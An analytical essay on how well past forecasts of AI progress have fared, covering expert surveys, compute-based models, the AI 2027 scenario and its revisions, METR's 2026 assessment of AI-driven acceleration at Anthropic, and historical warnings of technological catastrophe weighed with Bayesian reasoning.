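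From his reading of the histories, Muehlhauser concludes that after about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI arriving within the next few decades, partly because they remembered the embarrassment of the 1960s. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that it would take conceptual breakthroughs and "five to 500 years". Excitement rose again in the early 1980s over "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules to a narrow job. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Investors in expert systems expected useful products, but Muehlhauser found little sign that they expected anything like a human mind, so it is misleading to count the 1980s as a second failed forecast of human-level AI.

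The best-known attempt to study the whole record is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. If people say "about twenty years" whatever year it is, their answers contain very little information about AI.

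In a collection of individual AI forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close-knit group borrow each other's reasons, so ten of their forecasts may amount to two or three independent ones. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts between the 1972 survey and 2005, so the record for those three decades consists mostly of forecasts by people who chose to publish a date.

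### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked people who had published at leading AI conferences to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and 352 replied. Several years later, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their median predictions with what had happened and counted six milestones that arrived earlier than expected and six that were late. Its table seems to show at least seven late ones, but this makes little difference to the overall result. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and a mostly new sample.

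| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | When it happened, on Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not yet |
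| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | not yet |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam maths contest | 2051 | 2027 | not yet |

Alexander was impressed by the first survey but appalled by the second, from 2022. Nine of the 2022 milestones came early and none came late. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the experts had given them a 10% chance of happening. Three of the nine had happened before the survey went out, and respondents may have assumed that a question about poker couldn't refer to something AI had done in 2019. But this kind of confusion can't explain their forecasts for the five other milestones met by ChatGPT, which appeared three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

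The count of nine early milestones and no late ones is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems, because Alexander was writing before any of the 2022 dates had passed, when no milestone could yet be late. A fairer test is to compare the eight milestones out of 32 that arrived this early with the roughly three that would have if the experts' 10% figures had been right. By that test the experts did underestimate progress, although three of the eight had already been reached, or nearly reached, when they made their forecasts, and one product was responsible for most of the rest.

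Alexander suspects that the same kind of expert did well in 2016 and badly in 2022 because people tend to answer such questions with a habitual number of years rather than a date. They say a task that sounds fairly hard is five or ten years away, whenever they are asked. Platt's Law, an old joke, similarly holds that forecasts always put transformative AI 30 years away. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if experts had kept to a fixed date, and would have moved six years if they had kept to a fixed number of years. On this explanation, the 2016 experts were partly lucky, because their habitual number happened to be about right.

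The wording of the questions affected the answers even more, as it did in the survey figures that Carlsmith cites. In 2016, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. For every *occupation*, which is close to the same thing, the median was 2138.

The largest underestimate was in mathematics. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to match the best Putnam competitors in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the top human score was 90. The company graded its own model, and the model had far more computing power than a human contestant, but the forecast was still about 25 years too late. Simon's chess prediction was too early by a similar amount.

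Practised forecasters do somewhat better than surveyed experts, though AI seems to be a hard subject for them too. Predictions on Metaculus beat a simple formula based on how often an event had happened before, by 0.88 points for questions about AI and 1.25 points for questions in general. The margin for AI questions was thus 70% of the general one, though Alexander calls it about half as good. The AI questions may have been harder.

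### Calculating a date from computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the model behind Carlsmith's figure for transformative AI, based its forecast on a calculation instead of gut feeling. She used analogies with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. Her estimates ranged from the computation a human brain does while growing up to all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. She then estimated when someone could afford that much, given cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

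Scott Alexander reviewed the report in 2026. He thought that most of its reasoning had held up, but that its date now looked much too late, mainly because algorithms had improved faster than Cotra assumed. A mistake in a rate of growth can do a lot of damage. If a milestone needs *G* times today's effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware), and the total grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is

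$$t = \frac{\log G}{\log g}$$

years. With invented figures, a millionfold increase takes 12.6 years at threefold annual growth and only 6 years at tenfold growth.

No one can score Cotra's median of 2050 yet, because that year is a long way off and transformative AI may still turn out to need much more than computing power. Her method still has an advantage over a bare guess, because a reader in 2026 can check her inputs, see which number was wrong, and recompute the date.

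### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, helped to score the 421 entries. Half of the forecasters expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. If people with these views always exaggerate AI progress, their forecasts for the year should have been too high.

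| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's result) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
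| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's respondents overestimated one benchmark score, underestimated two and were almost exactly right about the other two. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was opening, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and left respondents less progress to predict on that benchmark. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's AGI timeline is right.

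The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. OpenAI rated its models for several kinds of danger, and the survey included questions on whether the ratings would rise. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three rose. Together, these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are a very small sample.

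The forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, forecasters who extended the trend they cited would have reached only about $19 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

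A group that was probably more enthusiastic about AI progress than almost anyone else underestimated sales by half. Less enthusiastic forecasters seem to have made larger underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, a leading American company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and a superintelligent one by the end of that year. They presented this as a plausible path, though some of them expected slower progress. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was at one point around 2031.

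Few forecasters go back to grade their own scenarios, but AI Futures Project did so in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It judged that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, where the superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until about March 2028. The same slowdown would delay a milestone forecast two years ahead by about one year, and one forecast twenty years ahead by nearly eleven.

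By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised the grade to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). During the year, they also moved their own expected dates earlier. The table gives their medians for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
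|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Medians alone make these forecasts look more precise than they are. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

Much of the spring revision came from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought the horizon was doubling every five and a half months and now thought it was doubling every four. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was based more on judgement than measurement,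 and at a doubling every four months it brings the date forward by about six months.

In August the authors added a method that needs only three numbers. Let *U* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that *U* − 1, the extra speed, doubles every *d* months. If it is now *U*₀ and an automated coder corresponds to *U*₁, the wait is

$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right).$$

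Kokotajlo's medians were *U*₀ = 2, *d* = 5 and *U*₁ = 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and so an automated coder in May 2028. But *U*₀, the current speed-up, is hard to estimate. A METR experiment had found speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in a survey. Putting 4 into the formula gives an automated coder in September 2027, while 1.04 gives one in spring 2030, about two and a half years later.

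### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the findings of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. Its researchers examined scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, they add that they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

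The clearest public evidence for this is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models) did not cause the acceleration. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the present speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone, but thought other causes had been important in late 2025.

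Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. The assessment also discloses that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster.

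That is a fair reason for secrecy if the speed-up is real, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It was also willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR's researchers thought a public risk report Anthropic issued in August understated the acceleration.

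The evidence that outsiders can see is not very steady. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) lists some of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. In informal Slack polls, employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls very little weight because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

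Five days later, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about what follows if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling and the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive of their models, Kokotajlo's. On this measure, the world was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though that spring they had estimated that it was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. They moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's whole human research staff, to 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

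A forecaster who sees a result her model called 4% likely can doubt the model or the result. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a speed-up this large if it was real, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Starting from 4%, the probability that it is real rises only to

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.2} \approx 14\%.$$

These error rates are invented, but someone who really trusted the August model should have remained doubtful about METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues instead decided that the model was wrong, and published a list of possible faults without firmly concluding which was responsible. This is reasonable for a model with such rough inputs. It also means that the model's agreement with other methods, which had encouraged them in August, was weaker evidence than they thought.

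They supported the new date with several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave 2027 and one mid-2028. These results are close but not independent, because several use Anthropic's data on its own automation or its employees' reports of how much AI helps them.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Mowshowitz himself had expected roughly the actual result, and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. These people all followed AI for a living and worried about it, and most of them had guessed too low.

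### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed that the pace of OpenAI's models had similarly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speedup, since they weren't yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, perhaps because the company benefited from reasoning models later.

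This fits some other evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. Catching up would also explain why METR's estimate falls when other companies' models are included, since a company that is catching up moves faster than the frontier. But METR's researchers had allowed for other causes in late 2025 and thought AI's share had grown since. Catching up also becomes a less likely explanation the longer Anthropic maintains its pace after reaching the frontier.

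Another possibility is that Anthropic spent more on experiments. METR had ruled out a faster increase in *training* compute. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company would have had every reason to buy more of it as AI made its researchers more productive. He uses a model in which

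$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is computing power for research. Suppose that both doubled. Progress would double too, but labour by itself would have raised it only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Accounting for the extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, on Tadepalli's estimate. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam describes, similarly found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up.

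The cause of progress matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement. If progress comes mostly from spending rather than from AI, it will slow when the company can't increase its spending as quickly. Tadepalli's account combines the two, since AI gives the company its reason to buy more computing power, but somebody still has to pay for it and build the data centres.

Naam doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long.

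Part of this gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Exponential growth could also close a hundredfold gap, which is about seven doublings, in a little over two years if task lengths doubled every four months. Naam replies that the gap is widening. From June to October, task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than either the scenario or the METR trend implied.

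If that continues, the early dates will be much harder to defend. But people probably give harder work to a model they trust more, which would hide some of its improvement. AI that fails at long tasks could also still double the pace of research by doing thousands of short ones for people who check the results. Naam's figures therefore don't contradict METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. They are more direct evidence against forecasts that AI will soon replace the researchers altogether.

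### Capabilities and consequences

The commentator Richard Hanania distinguishes two predictions from people in the AI industry, that AI will improve very fast and that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true but the second has not. He finds this more puzzling because of how good AI has become, since he would expect such capable AI to have produced economic growth and job losses.

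Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasts partly supports him. The forecasters did best on benchmarks and worst on real-world effects. The review quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern. It grew nearly fivefold in 2025, and by February 2026 Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project. This suggests that customers find the models useful, although $30 billion in revenue is tiny compared with the world economy.

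Several things can delay or limit a capability's effects. A model may do well on tidy test questions but badly on messy work, as Naam's data suggest. Companies take time to reorganise. The tasks AI can't do may hold up the rest, as when a program writes code in a minute but a person needs a day to review it. In his 1960 forecast, Simon already distinguished what machines would be *able* to do from the work people would keep.

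Slow transformation counts against some arguments for existential risk more than others. It supports the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, who agreed that powerful AI was coming but expected the world to change slowly around it. It also weakens scenarios in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI. It has less bearing on *AI 2027*, where the crucial events happen inside one company's research department before most of the economy has changed much. An outsider watching growth and employment would see little to distinguish such a scenario from one in which nothing dangerous was coming.

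### Why a list of misses has no error rate

Until AGI exists, every forecast of its arrival that has come due must be wrong, so the missed dates that sceptics sometimes collect, from Simon onwards, don't show that such forecasts always fail. Suppose that in 2000 a hundred people each chose a different year from 2001 to 2100, and that AGI will arrive in 2050. At the end of 2026, 26 of them have been proved wrong and none right, a failure rate of 100% that would be the same if AGI were never going to arrive.

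AI enthusiasts have a similar list, of things people said AI would never do. It also contains only failed predictions, because a prediction that something will never happen can be disproved but not confirmed. A prediction made in 1970 that a computer would never write a great novel, for example, would not be on the list, because it may still be right.

Even for milestones that AI has reached, a list of striking predictions leaves out the dull ones, such as those of the 42% who said in 1972 that human-level AI was more than 50 years off. Such lists also usually omit probabilities, although Good gave wide ranges with his dates. Nobody knows how many forecasts people made in total, so the share that were wrong cannot be calculated.

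A survey with a fixed list of questions and a common deadline avoids these problems. The AI Digest survey had both, with every forecast coming due at the end of 2025, so it can provide a fair error rate for one-year forecasts of benchmark scores by people who follow AI closely. Applying that rate to a forecast of superintelligence would assume that superintelligence is about as hard to predict as benchmark scores, but the same forecasters were less accurate even about the next year's sales.

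## Past warnings of technological catastrophe

People have warned for about a century that technology would soon destroy civilisation, and it has not. Some critics see warnings about AI as the latest of these failed predictions. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) traces the fear of AI back to the population scare of the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would soon run out of food. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) supported similar fears with a computer model, World3. Recht thinks that charts and simulations made these warnings look more objective than they were, and that AI forecasters are repeating the argument that something is growing exponentially and will kill everyone if it keeps growing.

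Correct warnings can take this form too. Recht notices the same language among climate activists, though he has more sympathy for them and accepts that their models fit centuries of evidence. Telling a good exponential forecast from a bad one requires examining what is growing and what might stop it.

Recht also calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". They collect what engineers and executives say they want to build, so he isn't impressed when companies with trillions of dollars to spend make parts of them come true. This is a fair reason to give the forecasters less credit for their correct predictions. But it weakens his comparison with Ehrlich, because nobody was spending trillions of dollars to bring about a famine. A feared technology is more likely to arrive if companies are trying hard to build it. Recht seems to agree, since he ends by saying that we should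 be scared of what the technologists want.

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor dates the first popular fear of technological catastrophe to the years just after the First World War, when writers and politicians began to expect that new weapons would end civilisation. After 1945, fear of nuclear blasts gave way to fear of fallout and then of nuclear winter, while fear of overpopulation and pollution gave way to fear of global warming. In his account, each scare begins with sound reasoning about something that would be fatal if taken to an extreme. Somebody then vividly describes it happening within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest, even though nobody has settled the argument.

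Landau-Taylor doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that the failure of the vivid pictures may have little logical bearing on the more abstract case. He mainly objects to the leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", so his history counts most heavily against the predicted dates. He also complains that the careful thinkers speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong, yet they lend their authority to people who are less careful.

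### What became of five warnings

A warning of disaster is a false alarm in the ordinary sense only if the danger was never real. A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people prevented it or because the technology never arrived.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone started. Famines killed many people that decade, including in Bangladesh, but nowhere near that number. The problem was real. World population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and feeding so many people with 1960s crop yields would have been very hard. But plant breeders had been working on the problem since the 1940s, and India brought in a record wheat harvest the year the book came out. People averted the danger, though not because of Ehrlich's warning. His worst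 mistake was to be sure that no remedy could work in time.

*The Limits to Growth*, by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported runs of the World3 computer model under several sets of assumptions. Population and industry collapsed before 2100 if nobody changed course, but not if people stabilised both early enough. The date for the main projection has therefore not yet passed.

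Critics usually point instead to the book's table of how long known mineral reserves would last. Suppose reserves would last *s* years at the present rate of use, but use grows by a fraction *r* each year. They then last

$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + rs)}{r}$$

years. The book gave aluminium 100 years at constant use. With growth of 6.4% a year, that falls to 31 years, and five times as much ore extends it only to 55. The arithmetic is right, but the world did not run out of aluminium in 2003. Reserves include only the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow as prices rise and methods improve. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that metals and fossil fuels are far more abundant now than they were then. On resources, then, the danger was at least much further off than the 31-year figure suggested. Pollution is a different matter, because he also says that most wealthy countries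 made industry clean up during the 1970s. That danger was real, and people reduced it.

**Molecular nanotechnology.** In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In the "grey goo" scenario, some of them escape and turn the living world into more copies. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that such machines could not work. Drexler disagreed, though he later said that factories would not need replicators that could survive outside them. Nobody has built the machines he described. Those who expected the technology soon, as Yudkowsky once did, were wrong about the date, but the claim about what escaped replicators would do has never been tested. In the terms of Cappelen and colleagues, a technical plateau has so far kept people safe from grey goo. A plateau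 looks less likely to protect people from AI, because AI systems already exist and are improving.

**The year 2000 bug.** Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. People feared that power grids, banks and aircraft would fail. Programmers spent years on repairs, at a cost usually put at several hundred billion dollars. American and Russian officers worked together so that a glitch in either side's warning systems would not start a nuclear war. On the day, the failures were mostly small. In one case, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of 154 pregnant women and so gave them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

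The Y2K bug was real, and repairing it prevented a lot of damage. It is hard to say how much, because many small businesses and some countries that prepared very little also had few serious problems. They may have benefited from software that vendors had already fixed, or the worst predictions may have been exaggerated. The comparison with AI is also weak in one important respect, because engineers knew by 1999 exactly how to fix the bug, whereas nobody has an agreed method for making a superintelligent system do what people want.

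**Ozone depletion.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. That would let in more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, much deeper than models had predicted. In 1987 governments agreed to phase down CFCs. CFC levels have since fallen, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

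The replacement of CFCs is the clearest case of people averting a disaster because of a warning. The warning began as theory, before anyone had measured the damage. Palladium lists the case among its examples of how industry was "perfectly able to solve these problems". Industry did supply the substitutes, but governments that had listened to the chemists pushed it hard to do so.

The five cases are not a representative sample, and only the mineral table comes close to being a plain false alarm. A critic who counts all five as failures treats two of them as evidence that such dangers are imaginary, even though people prevented one danger and nobody could create the other.

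### Coffee and crying wolf

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has compared the fear of AI to old fears about coffee, as *the doomers were right* recounts. Scott Alexander replied that one groundless fear can't show that another is groundless. People also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, and both killed a great many people. To draw a general rule from the coffee example, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he thinks nobody has.

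Alexander also argued that a speaker who goes looking for a fear that came to nothing is certain to find one, whether or not AI is dangerous. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore one, and the example should change nobody's mind. An example drawn at random from all past fears would be slightly stronger evidence. Alexander admitted that his own side makes the same kind of argument. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story is a good warning against certainty, but it gives very little reason to think superintelligence is possible.

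The fear of coffee was not clearly mistaken. Rulers thought that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people who met in them did help to organise the French Revolution. *the doomers were right* goes further and claims that television and the internet damaged people's ability to read complex works, as critics had warned. That claim is debatable, but many items are on the usual lists of silly fears because they sound silly, without anyone having checked them.

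The fear of war between 1918 and 1939 is harder to dismiss. Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, quotes Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warning Parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The war began seven years later, included the bombing of cities he had feared, and killed about 7% of Europe's population. Landau-Taylor counts the warning as a failed prophecy because civilisation survived and the bombed cities soon recovered. The prediction did fail as Baldwin stated it, but anyone who ignored him in 1932 because people are always predicting doom would have made a terrible mistake.

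In 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, investigated whether AI safety advocates had "cried wolf", beginning with warnings about earlier technologies. Victorian doctors thought that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers objected to overhead electric wires after several deaths. The contributor found no serious claim that either technology would kill everyone. In 2008 a man in Hawaii did sue to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe, while AI researchers have no such agreement about AI.

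The contributor then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. The nearest was a report that the protest group StopAI had once claimed that every model above a fairly low level of training compute risked causing extinction, but the contributor couldn't confirm it. Other replies mistook concerns about misuse or calls for regulation for predictions of catastrophe. OpenAI delayed its model GPT-2 in 2019 because of worries about misuse such as disinformation, and a call to regulate models above a certain size is not a prediction that they will kill anyone. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people was 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call that a false alarm before 2043.

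The request was a weak search because fewer than 10,000 people saw it, and most of them were probably sympathetic. The result may also reflect Landau-Taylor's point that careful people avoid predictions that could fail, an explanation less flattering to AI safety advocates. The contributor did propose a deadline, saying it would be fair to conclude that the movement had cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity had not appeared within ten years at most.

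### Which past cases count

Estimating a probability from history requires choosing which past cases resemble this one, a set forecasters call a reference class. The largest available is all predictions of doom. If something has failed to happen *n* times out of *n*, a traditional rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening next time. The rule assumes that every possible rate was equally likely at the start. Ten failed prophecies would then give AI doom a probability of about 8%, and a hundred would give it about 1%. A critic could make the figure as low as he liked by adding religious prophecies, even though their failure is almost no evidence about computers.

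No one has a proper list of past warnings to count from. *marcel2's quick takes* proposes that somebody fund a dataset of past claims that a new technology would cause catastrophe, recording among other things whether several people working on the technology shared the fear.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%. Prospect reports both statements and criticises journalists for assuming that these people must know best because they make the technology. It suggests that warnings of disaster and promises of wonders both advertise how powerful AI is.

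That suspicion has some basis, but experts who warn for commercial reasons have usually attacked someone else's product. Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, campaigned against a rival's alternating current as dangerous and arranged for animals to be killed with it in public. Coxon, by contrast, warned about his own employer and left his job.

Warnings from a technology's developers have a mixed record. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which in 1947 set its "Doomsday Clock" at seven minutes to midnight. There has been no nuclear war since, but hardly anybody thinks the danger was imaginary. Szilard's 1950 warning that bombs laced with cobalt could poison the whole Earth was less reliable. Palladium points out that the weather would spread the fallout too unevenly, and that nobody built such a bomb. In 1974 leading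 molecular biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They resumed the work under strict safety rules, which they relaxed as the years passed without harm. These cases are too few to show how often such warnings are right, but they suggest that developers' fears deserve investigation, which may find that they were exaggerated.

A very different class consists of species that have met a more capable rival. The worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started from one example, the disappearance of many large mammals after people reached new continents. People still disagree about how much the climate contributed to these extinctions. But more large animals survived in Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans, and rats and pigeons have thrived because of humans.

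Putting AI in this class requires assuming that it will be more capable than people and will compete with them for its own ends, which means already accepting most of the argument for existential risk. Someone who groups AI with coffee and trains has assumed that it is an ordinary tool, and has rejected most of the argument before looking at any history. The choice of class can't settle the disagreement because it depends on these assumptions.

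### What survivors can infer

Like the list of missed AGI dates, a list of past extinction forecasts can contain only failures, in this case because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Its failure rate would be 100% whether the dangers were tiny or enormous, so by itself the rate is not evidence of how large they were.

Our survival might still tell us something. Suppose humanity has faced ten independent dangers, each with the same chance of killing everyone, and that this chance was either 1% or 20%. The probabilities of surviving all ten are

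$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.80^{10} \approx 0.11,$$

so survival favours the lower figure by about 8 to 1. Somebody who started out thinking the two equally likely should now be 89% sure of the lower one. Her estimate for an eleventh danger of the same kind would fall from 10.5% to about 3%.

Humanity's survival of past dangers is useful evidence against very high risks but not against moderate ones. Surviving ten dangers favours a 1% risk from each over a 10% risk by only 2.6 to 1, and over a 5% risk by 1.5 to 1. It is also hard to find ten such dangers. Of the five warnings above, only grey goo was supposed to kill everyone, and nobody has built the machines, so it doesn't count as a danger humanity has survived.

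Some people think that survivors can't use this kind of reasoning at all. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that historical records make deadly events look rarer than they are, because nobody is around to record the ones that kill all observers. They imagined a supervolcano that has a probability *P* of erupting in a million-year period, and that people have a probability *Q* of surviving. For people who exist at the end of that period, the probability that it contained an eruption is

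$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}.$$

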